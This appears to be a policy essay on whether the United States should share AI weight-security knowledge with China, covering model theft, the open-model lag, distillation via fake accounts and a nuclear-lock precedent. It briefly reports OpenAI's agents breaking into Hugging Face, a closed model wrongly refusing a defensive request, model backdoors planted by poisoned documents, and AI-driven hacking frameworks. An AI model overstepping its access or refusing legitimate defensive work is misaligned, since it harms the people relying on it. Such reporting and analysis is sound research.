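China may not need much help, because its developers could hire Chinese security companies without telling a foreign rival anything. One such company, 360, is a major supplier to Chinese government and business customers. It has published *大模型安全漏洞报告*, a report on vulnerabilities in large models that covers poisoned data, back doors and other attacks. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, has said that China needs to develop its own version of Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that he would rather build Chinese tools than rely on American ones.

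General security expertise does not fully prepare someone to protect an enormous file that researchers must use every day. A young Chinese laboratory may also have little access to what the country's best security specialists know, especially if they work for the state. But outside estimates suggest that American laboratories could not stop a determined state from stealing their weights either. American laboratories' advice could help a Chinese start-up that had neglected the basics, but there is less reason to expect it to help a large company that already had good defences.

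Chinese companies may also distrust any advice they get. The Ministry of State Security has warned that using American models through unofficial resellers may expose people to back doors and espionage, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who believes these warnings will wonder whether an American security recommendation contains a deliberate weakness.

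Distrust reduces the value of some kinds of American help much more than others. Chinese laboratories would be most suspicious of hardware and finished software, which are hard to inspect completely. If a laboratory followed American advice to rely on the protected part of an Nvidia processor, it would have to trust an American company with its secrets. A published cryptographic method is easier to accept, because Chinese mathematicians can check it themselves.

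Asking for help can also reveal a weakness, so the companies that most need advice may have the strongest reason not to ask for it. A company that asks how to keep contractors away from its weights suggests that it has not yet managed to do so. American intelligence officers could learn from the question, as Chinese officers could from the answer. If Beijing did make leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, an engineer might also worry that describing her employer's weak points to an American would count as one.

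The Chinese commitments leave some room for cooperation. Signatories promise to share with other countries their experience and good practice in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. A Chinese company could cite that promise to justify joining a discussion of general security standards, but could much less easily use it to justify giving a frank account of its own vulnerabilities.

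## Estimating what the United States would risk

An exchange could hurt the United States even if China gained little from it. Chinese agents might use what they learned to steal American weights. Chinese developers might use it to keep private the kinds of models that American companies and researchers now download. American intelligence agencies might find it harder to see what Chinese laboratories are doing. The harm from a theft depends on how far ahead American models are, which several organisations have tried to measure. The other two losses are harder to estimate.

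### How disclosure could make theft easier

The expected loss to the United States from a disclosure is roughly $\Delta p \times V$, where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance of a theft and $V$ is the value of what the thief would get. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of $\Delta p$ for an AI laboratory. $\Delta p$ should be close to zero for a published standard and much higher for facts about a particular site.

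If good security should survive disclosure, the risk from disclosing any defence ought to be low. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers often apply the same idea more widely. A defence that works only while nobody understands it may fail as soon as an employee changes sides. A laboratory that can't safely describe its defences therefore already has a problem, because a capable state may learn about them anyway. Describing them could even help, since outsiders might find and report mistakes.

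In the summer of 2026, American technology companies made a similar argument in a joint letter against a ban on open weights. According to the think tank CEPA, the letter cited open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". But the companies were writing about models, which thousands of people can download and test. Few well-meaning people can test the defences of a laboratory's server room, and a rival state that found a flaw would have every reason to keep it secret.

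The argument also assumes that defenders can repair a weakness before attackers use it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's work on the subject, describes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model used security fixes that the browser's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. A published fix is defensive knowledge, but it also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Firefox users eventually receive the update, but a laboratory might need years to replace vulnerable hardware.

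Disclosing a weakness does little harm if the laboratory has already fixed it or can fix it quickly, but a lot of harm if the weakness will last.

### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

A thief's head start depends on the open-model lag, the time open models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

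For each day in the period, the researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They recorded the time between the two dates as that day's lag.

The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Its test was generous, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

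Epoch gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, and the index can only include models with enough public results.

The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

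AISI also let the models attack simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

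Newer open models have not clearly closed the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

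*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), seems to show a shorter lag. It says that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could when the company announced it about five months earlier. But if Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, they reach January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On that reading, GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but was not as good at it.

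A general index can also give a shorter lag than Epoch's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
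| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

From the lag it is easy to estimate how long a stolen copy stays ahead. If the lag is $L$, the thief takes the weights a time $t$ after the model's release, and getting the copy to work takes a further time $d$, then the advantage lasts

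$$A = L - t - d.$$

If open models lag by four months, and a thief steals a model one month after its release and takes two weeks to deploy it, the thief is ahead for $4 - 1 - 0.5 = 2.5$ months. That lead grows to 4.5 months with the six-month lag from Epoch's stricter test, and to 5.5 months with the seven-month lag at the top of the range for hacking. With a four-month lag, a thief who waits four months after release gains no lead, because an equally good model is free by then.

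Suppose, for illustration, that a careless exchange raised the chance of such a theft from 10% to 12% a year. The average loss would be $0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05$ months of lead, or about a day and a half. Such a small average can still include a rare but serious loss, and it is only as reliable as the figure of two and a half months.

### Why two and a half months may be too low

The estimate assumes that the theft happens after release. If a thief takes a model three months before release, $t$ is $-3$ and the advantage lasts six and a half months. If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may not know there is a lead to measure. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which shows that a dangerous ability can exist for some time before the public has access to it.

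A model can also score well on a general index but lag far behind in one skill. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as near the top of industry benchmarks when it came out in July. But AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder. One of their tests measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. A state that wanted a model for hacking would care about that gap and could ignore the general index. Some useful abilities may have no public test.

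Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits a particular era, so one fixed set of tests is a poor guide to how the gap between open and closed models changes. Once a test is easy for both, it no longer separates them.

An intruder who keeps access can steal more than once. Suppose an American laboratory releases a better model every four months and the intruder copies each one a month later. If each theft gives the thief 2.5 months of advantage, three thefts a year would give $3 \times 2.5 = 7.5$ months. An exchange that revealed a lasting weakness would therefore do more harm than one that helped with a single break-in.

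A thief can also use the copy to speed up AI research, which was Banerjee's worry about internal models. If a stolen model made a Chinese laboratory 20% faster for two and a half months, it would gain the laboratory about half a month of progress. The laboratory would keep that progress after open models caught up with the stolen one. The 20% is a guess, but the gain grows with the stolen model's ability and the length of its lead over open models.

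Other factors make two and a half months too high. Two weeks is fast for anybody who doesn't already have the hardware and software to run a very large model. Chips may also be getting scarcer for Chinese companies. On 19 November a US rule began to require licences for Chinese use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese state might also already have access to private Chinese models better than any open one, in which case a stolen American model would be less of an improvement.

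A stolen copy of an ordinary released model probably gives a few months' advantage, but the estimate for an unreleased model with unusual abilities is too uncertain to be reassuring.

### Distillation, a route that weight security does not close

Weight security keeps the weight file from leaving the building, but a developer that sells access to a model sends out its answers all day. In distillation, someone writes a large set of questions, collects the answers of a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. A simple version adjusts the weaker model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

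$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the strong model's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the weaker model gives to that answer. As the sum falls, the weaker model becomes more likely to answer as the strong one did. Developers often do this with their own models, and it is a normal way to make a small model better.

Someone using a closed developer's model to train a rival can look like an ordinary customer. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June 2026. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 13 a day, which a busy programmer might easily reach.

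Distillation is only a partial substitute for theft. It lets a developer gain some of a released model's ability without breaking into anything, but it does not work on unreleased models, which would be the most valuable to steal. It also copies only the output that users can see. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Stolen weights would make distillation much easier, because a thief could read that working directly and produce as much training material as the available chips allowed, without needing fake accounts that could be blocked.

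Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be an example of these limits. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation might explain it. Closed American models refuse many hacking requests, so anyone who trained on their answers would find few good examples to copy. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into coding.

American companies are also getting better at blocking distillation. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. It released the much smaller GLM-5.4 on 23 November instead, and the chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

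If Chinese developers slow down like this, a stolen copy becomes more valuable. With an eight-month lag, a theft that now gives an advantage of two and a half months would give six and a half. Commey's model of competing routes shows the same effect. With a theft rate of 0.05 a year, perfect weight security added only about three weeks to the expected wait. If distillation made up 0.40 of the total rate and developers had already stopped it, the same security would add a little over two months. These rates are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. The more the United States blocks the other routes, the more it needs to protect its weights and the more careful it has to be about what it shares.

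### The dispute over distillation in 2026

The public dispute began in February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and matched its timing to the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to TechInformed, some of the evidence against Moonshot was technical data in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

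This evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The joint advisory from three American agencies that month added official support.

In July the White House itself alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor. On 22 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, Güldoğan (2026) reported. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence.

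Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*). Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing meant that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

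Lambert's objection weakens the claim about Fable and K3, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's accusations from February, which concerned earlier Claude models. One of Reuters' unnamed sources also said in November that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Together, this evidence makes it likely that some Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale. How much this contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less clear.

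The dispute may make any sharing of security knowledge politically risky. The best reason to think so is Bessent's testimony to a House committee, where he called "distill" "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. At the same hearing he described himself as the person who manages the relationship with China on AI. An official in that position would find it hard to explain why American experts were giving private security advice to Moonshot. If the government put Moonshot on the Entity List, some of that advice might also need a licence.

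But the risk would depend on the kind of sharing. The two governments still had an AI dialogue planned for September after the July accusations, and Just Security suggested using it to discuss common testing standards. CEPA's commentary calls for verification, crisis hotlines and incident reporting, and argues that none of these requires trusting Beijing. American industry is also divided. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions on Chinese open models, and OpenAI and Google joined later. Anthropic did not sign. Talks between governments about published standards would attract some criticism, but probably much less than directly helping a company that American officials accuse of theft.

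### Losing models that Americans now use

If better security helped Chinese developers to close their models, American users would lose access to future versions of models they rely on. Investors valued Cursor, the coding start-up that built partly on Kimi K2.5, at $29.3 billion in November 2025. Thorbecke cites an estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. People sometimes repeat this as 80% of all American start-ups. If only a quarter of the companies that pitch to the firm used open-source AI, the share of all pitching companies that use Chinese models would be about 20%.

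Wider measures also show fast growth. Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Not all of those tokens come from Chinese models, but two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are among the strongest open models available.

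Low prices explain part of the demand. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In an older pair, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the other model cost $12.50.

Some users also need the weights themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model misclassified the request as attempted hacking and refused it. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights, and government testers prefer to have them. AISI planned to wait for Kimi K3's weights before running its usual tests. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, the American and British governments would have known less about a model they were worried about.

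Advice on weight security probably would not cause many developers to close their models. A company can close a model by not uploading it, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November, probably for commercial reasons. Advice would matter more if Beijing wanted to keep models secret but hesitated because laboratories couldn't protect them. Even then, Americans would keep every model they had already downloaded, and could turn to open models from Nvidia, Google, the French company Mistral and others. They would lose the difference between the best Chinese open model and the best remaining one.

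The United States would also benefit in some ways. Fedasiuk warns that companies that build on Chinese models may inherit hidden back doors, and cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a mid-sized model. Criminals would also have to wait longer for strong models without effective safeguards. According to CEPA, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. An administration that might impose such a ban is unlikely to see Chinese closure as a serious loss, even though many American companies would.

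### Helping China to keep secrets from American intelligence

A laboratory that protects its weights well will usually protect other information on the same network. If Chinese laboratories adopted better security practices from the United States, American intelligence agencies might learn less about unreleased models, training methods and work for the Chinese military. There is little public evidence about how much the agencies learn now, so any estimate of this loss is an inference.

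American agencies have less reason than Chinese ones to steal a model for their own use, because the best American models are ahead. They would care more about learning, for instance, that a Chinese laboratory had trained a model with new hacking abilities and didn't intend to publish it. Open releases give some warning of new abilities without any spying, but only after training has finished. The more Chinese developers hold back, as Moonshot did with the more dangerous version of K3.1 Pro, the more useful other sources of intelligence become.

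Officials also want evidence for disputes like the one over distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform to collect answers from American models while avoiding detection. U.S. officials may have learned this from American companies' records, informants or spying. If any of the evidence came from inside Moonshot, stronger security there would make similar claims harder to support in the future.

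An American recommendation could also reveal American methods. If an expert from an intelligence agency urged Chinese laboratories to fix one obscure weakness first, her Chinese colleagues might reasonably wonder whether the agency had been using it. If she didn't mention the weakness, the agency could keep using it, but her advice would be less honest and Chinese suspicions of that advice would be justified. Experts from companies or universities who don't know what the agencies can do would avoid this problem.

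The loss should be small for published standards but could be large for practical help that turned a poorly defended laboratory into a well-defended one. Intelligence agencies can best judge the difference, but they have an interest in keeping Chinese laboratories easy to break into. If a president asked only them, they would probably say that even modest help was too much.

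## Judging whether unequal stakes make cooperation less attractive

The United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals, terrorists and hostile third countries. This shared interest is the best argument for an exchange, but it weakens whenever a developer publishes a strong model, because these groups have less reason to steal a model if they can download a strong one. Chinese open-weight releases therefore leave China with less to protect and also reduce how much both countries gain by protecting the weights that remain private.

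### What attackers do with models they can already get

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes how a hacking group used DeepSeek and another commercial language model to attack high-value targets. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as software that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that splits a break-in into smaller tasks. A person picks the targets and steps in at important decisions, and the model chooses the commands in between.

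In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of them. The techniques were familiar. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the model a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the keys in it still worked. A much better model would have added little there, because the victim had apparently not changed its keys in four years.

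The tool mainly made the hacking faster. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that a single operator could probably try more techniques against more targets than they could by hand.

The model may also have cost the group very little. In one break-in, the planning part of ARTEX used about 1.4 billion input tokens. In September, DeepSeek's lowest price for V4.1-Flash was $0.003 per million tokens, which applied at off-peak times to text its servers had recently processed. At that rate, all the input would have cost $1{,}400 \times 0.003 = 4.20$ dollars. The real bill was surely higher, since some of the text was new, the model also produced output, and the group may have used a different DeepSeek model. But even a bill a hundred times larger would be far below the $1 million that RAND's scale allows for the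 largest criminal operation to steal weights.

This campaign is only indirect evidence about third-party thieves, because CrowdStrike links the group to China. It is also unclear whether the attackers downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for its hosted service. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The campaign shows that capable attackers will use a cheap model that is easy to get, but not that they depend on open weights.

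Other cases involve attackers more like the third parties that both governments fear. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, according to iTnews. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page describes an unknown attacker who used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial organisations. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably an individual in China with no confirmed link to the state. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without human help, although the confirmed damage came from manual work.

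Apparently, none of these attackers needed to steal a model. This is consistent with cheap access reducing the demand for theft, but a thief who used a stolen model quietly would be less likely to appear in such reports.

Open weights do give attackers advantages that a hosted service doesn't. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open models because they can run them on their own machines and change their settings. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, either. The developer of ARTEX, for example, withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

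### When a third party would still steal

A thief who can already download a good model gains only the difference between that model and a stolen one. If the stolen model is worth $V_s$ to the thief and the best free one is worth $V_f$, an attempt that costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$ pays off when

$$p\,(V_s - V_f) > C.$$

If a gang could spend $1 million for a 10% chance of stealing a secret model, that model would have to be worth at least $10 million more to the gang than the free one for the attempt to break even. Each better open release raises $V_f$ and makes the theft less attractive. If the secret model is no better than the free one, the theft never pays, however badly the developer guards the weights.

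Running an open model is also cheaper than running a stolen one. Many companies will host an open model for a small fee, but a gang would struggle to get one of them to host stolen weights, so it would have to buy its own machines. A hostile state could afford that more easily than most criminals.

Attackers still have a reason to steal a secret model if it can do harm that free ones can't. Hacking is the clearest example so far, because the best open models still trail the best closed ones at it, and biology may become another. According to Ding and Anderson, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do actual harm. If only one closed model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a terrorist group would have good reason to steal it, even with hundreds of other strong models available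 for free. Such a group might also accept a financial loss, so the inequality would predict its behaviour poorly if the values were in dollars.

Making open models safer could strengthen this motive. When Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, it made the model less useful to attackers. If more developers do the same and keep stronger versions for themselves, the gap between free and secret models will grow. The two countries could then share a greater interest in weight security, even if no Chinese developer closes its flagship model. This is an inference, and it fails if developers never train the stronger versions.

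The two countries would benefit from an exchange in different ways. If American advice made a secret Chinese model harder to steal, Americans would be safer from criminals who might have used it. But that advice would not stop the criminals from stealing an American model and using it in China. China would be safer from such theft only if American laboratories also improved their security, for example by adopting a common standard stricter than their present practice.

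For an American laboratory, the proposed partner is also a leading suspect in attempts to steal its weights. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure includes many intrusions that had nothing to do with weights. Still, if the figure is roughly right, an American laboratory has more to fear from Chinese state hackers than from those of all third countries combined. Criminals are a further threat, but most of them are less capable.

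### Adding up the stakes

Two sums bring the benefits and costs of an exchange together:

$$\text{US net} = T - E - A$$

$$\text{Chinese net} = T + P + G - D$$

For both countries, $T$ is the harm from third-party thieves that the exchange prevents, though its size can differ between them. For the United States, $E$ is the loss from exposing its defences, and $A$ is the loss of access to Chinese models. For China, $P$ is the gain from protecting its own secret weights, $G$ is the gain from insight into American defences, and $D$ is the loss from acting on advice it distrusts and from revealing its own weaknesses.

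The scores in the table are invented to make the reasoning explicit. "Open" means leading Chinese developers publish their best models, and "closed" means they keep them secret.

| What the two sides share | China's models | US net | Chinese net |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standards | Open | 1 − 0 − 0 = **+1** | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = **0** |
| General standards | Closed | 3 − 0 − 1 = **+2** | 2 + 3 + 0 − 1 = **+4** |
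| Site details | Open | 1 − 5 − 0 = **−4** | 1 + 0 + 4 − 2 = **+3** |
| Site details | Closed | 3 − 5 − 1 = **−3** | 2 + 3 + 4 − 2 = **+7** |

For the United States, $T$ rises from 1 to 3 when China closes its models, because third parties can no longer download a strong one from China. For China, $T$ rises only from 1 to 2, assuming that American advice would do more to secure Chinese weights than American ones. $A$ is small because security advice would rarely cause a developer to close its models. $E$ is large for site details because they could help a state steal an unreleased model far ahead of any open one.

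With these scores, the kind of knowledge shared matters far more to the United States than Chinese release policy does. Sharing site details instead of standards lowers the U.S. total by five points whether or not China publishes its models, while Chinese closure changes the total by only one. The United States should be willing to discuss standards in either case, and should refuse to share site details.

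If China's developers are open, China gains nothing overall from general standards, so Beijing might see little reason to take part. It would gain three points from site details, but without the four points for learning about American defences, its total would be −1. An American negotiator should therefore be suspicious if a Chinese developer that publishes all its best models asks for details of alarm systems. The developer may have some secret checkpoints to protect, but spying would explain the request better.

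### Where the answer changes

Anyone can choose invented scores to get the answer they want, so it is more useful to see how far each score must move, with the others fixed, before a total changes sign.

| Case | The US total changes sign if | The Chinese total changes sign if |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, open | $E$ rises above 1 | It starts at zero, so any change in $P$ or $D$ decides it |
| Standards, closed | $E$ rises above 2 | $D$ rises above 5 |
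| Site details, open | $E$ falls below 1, or $T$ rises above 5 | $G$ falls below 1, or $D$ rises above 5 |
| Site details, closed | $E$ falls below 2, or $T$ rises above 6 | $D$ rises above 9 |

The American refusal to share site details is fairly robust. If China releases its weights openly, the refusal would change only if the benefit from stopping third parties were more than five times as large as the table assumes, or the harm from exposure were less than a fifth as large. The case for sharing standards is less robust, since a careless remark by an expert could push $E$ above 1.

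Chinese openness can determine whether the American total is positive or negative when exposure subtracts between one and two points. Research on confidential computing, for example, reveals more than a published standard but much less than a floor plan. If its score for $E$ were 1.5, the American total would be −0.5 with China open and +0.5 with China closed. The argument from unequal stakes is right about such cases. The United States should be less willing to share moderately sensitive knowledge with a country that publishes its models, because third parties can download a substitute for anything the exchange helps to protect.

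Nobody knows which Chinese developers will close their models next. If $q$ is the probability that China is closed during the life of an exchange, the average scores for general standards are $1 + q$ for the United States and $4q$ for China. At $q = 0.3$, these are 1.3 and 1.2. So even a moderate chance of closure gives China a reason to discuss standards while its developers are still publishing all their weights. For site details, the American average is $-4 + q$, which is negative for every $q$.

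Release policies also don't divide neatly into "open" and "closed." In late November 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model, while Moonshot published those of its best model. A weight-security standard agreed with both companies would be worth more to Alibaba than to Moonshot, because Alibaba's best weights are still secret.

### What the scores leave out

General standards score zero for exposure because they are already public, but meetings about them may prevent few thefts for the same reason. If the meetings changed nobody's behaviour, $T$ would be zero for both countries. With China open, the totals would be 0 for the United States and −1 for China, so neither country would gain from meeting. A positive score is justified only if the meetings persuade some laboratories to adopt measures sooner than they otherwise would.

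The sums also omit several effects on the American side:

- Better Chinese security could hide information from American intelligence agencies. If that loss were worth one point, sharing standards with an open China would bring the United States no net gain.
- The United States might learn something in return. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some reporting of incidents, so American officials could learn from that experience.
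- American officials would pay a political price for helping companies they accuse of distilling American models.

RAND's commentary describes another danger, that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a rival to drive faster. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that trusted its weight security might keep dangerous hacking models that it would otherwise have deleted, so more models could be stolen even though each was better protected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory has one dangerous model and a 10% yearly chance of losing it to theft. If better security cut the chance to 4% per model but encouraged the laboratory to keep three, the expected number of stolen models would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 a year. Good security could also make a laboratory more cautious, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

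Each sum also treats a country as a single actor. In China, a laboratory would bear most of $D$ when it admitted a weakness, while the intelligence services would get most of $G$. In the United States, the public would share the benefit of fewer crimes, while a single company might bear most of the harm from exposure. An exchange can therefore look attractive to a government but leave the companies it needs worse off.

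### What Washington told Moscow about nuclear locks

The best-known case of a country helping a rival secure its most dangerous technology involves permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have these locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

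Modern accounts may overstate what the Americans gave away. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" with Moscow, and RAND writes that it "shared technology", but neither identifies a drawing or component that changed hands. The best-known disclosure was a public speech in December 1962 by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, at an arms-control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet officials could learn from it that the locks existed and what they were for, but not how to build one. Private conversations may have gone further. On the public evidence, it is safer to say that Washington shared the idea of the locks and a general description of them.

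The difference matters because people cite the case as a precedent for sharing security technology with China. A public description is in the same class as general principles and standards, which score zero for exposure in the payoff table. The case therefore supports discussing with Beijing what good weight security requires. It offers very little support for handing over working designs, and none for sharing the details of a particular site.

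Washington was more hesitant to share the locks with Pakistan and China. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that American officials had considered giving the technology to Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks. Some feared that this would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the same worry had kept the Clinton administration from sharing it with China in the 1990s. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. In terms of the payoff model, the Americans thought $E$ was too high, and the Pakistanis thought $D$ was too high.

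According to RAND, American policymakers also hesitated over Pakistan because they thought that a government with better control over its weapons might keep more of them ready to fire, which would raise the overall risk. RAND also argues that a lack of earlier contact between experts impeded cooperation with both Pakistan and China, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it, while earlier contact had helped with the Soviet Union. If so, discussing dull general standards now could help prepare for a later emergency, a benefit that the payoff model leaves out. The AI dialogue that the United States and China planned for autumn 2026 could provide some of that contact.

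Three countries are too few to show which factor mattered most. The technology had also changed. Later locks were more closely integrated with the warhead than the simple early ones, so they were harder to describe safely. Weight security includes some knowledge that is easy to share safely, such as a rule about keeping few copies, and some that is harder to share safely, such as the inner workings of a processor.

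The comparison between warhead locks and weight security fails in three ways. Knowing how the locks worked did not help the Soviet Union take American warheads, but knowing how an American laboratory guards its servers could help China take the laboratory's models. The Soviet Union also kept its warheads to itself. If it had given working copies to anyone who asked, locks on the rest would have done little for American safety, and Chinese open-weight releases put the United States in a similar position. Finally, a lock stays on a stolen warhead, but a laboratory's guards and alarms do not protect a copied weight file, so weight security has to prevent the theft itself.

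### Unequal gains and no gains

In the payoff table, sharing standards with a closed China gives the United States two points and China four. Even when both sides benefit like this, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued, states worried about their own safety have to ask who will gain more, since a rival can turn its larger gain into power over them. This is known as the relative-gains objection.

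Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar worry, that cooperation might make a rival's AI more capable, but they think the risk is minimal when the two sides only write down what both already know, as they would for most general standards. However, a Chinese laboratory that gets better at keeping a strong model secret may gain an advantage over the United States even if the model becomes no more capable.

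A formula from another political scientist, Joseph Grieco, expresses the objection. If a state gains $V$ and its rival gains $W$, the value of the deal to the state is

$$U = V - k\,(W - V),$$

where $k$ measures how much the state minds its rival gaining more. At $k = 0$ the state considers only its own gain. For standards shared with a closed China, $U = 2 - 2k$, so the United States should refuse if $k$ is above 1. An official that worried about China would give up two points to deny it four.

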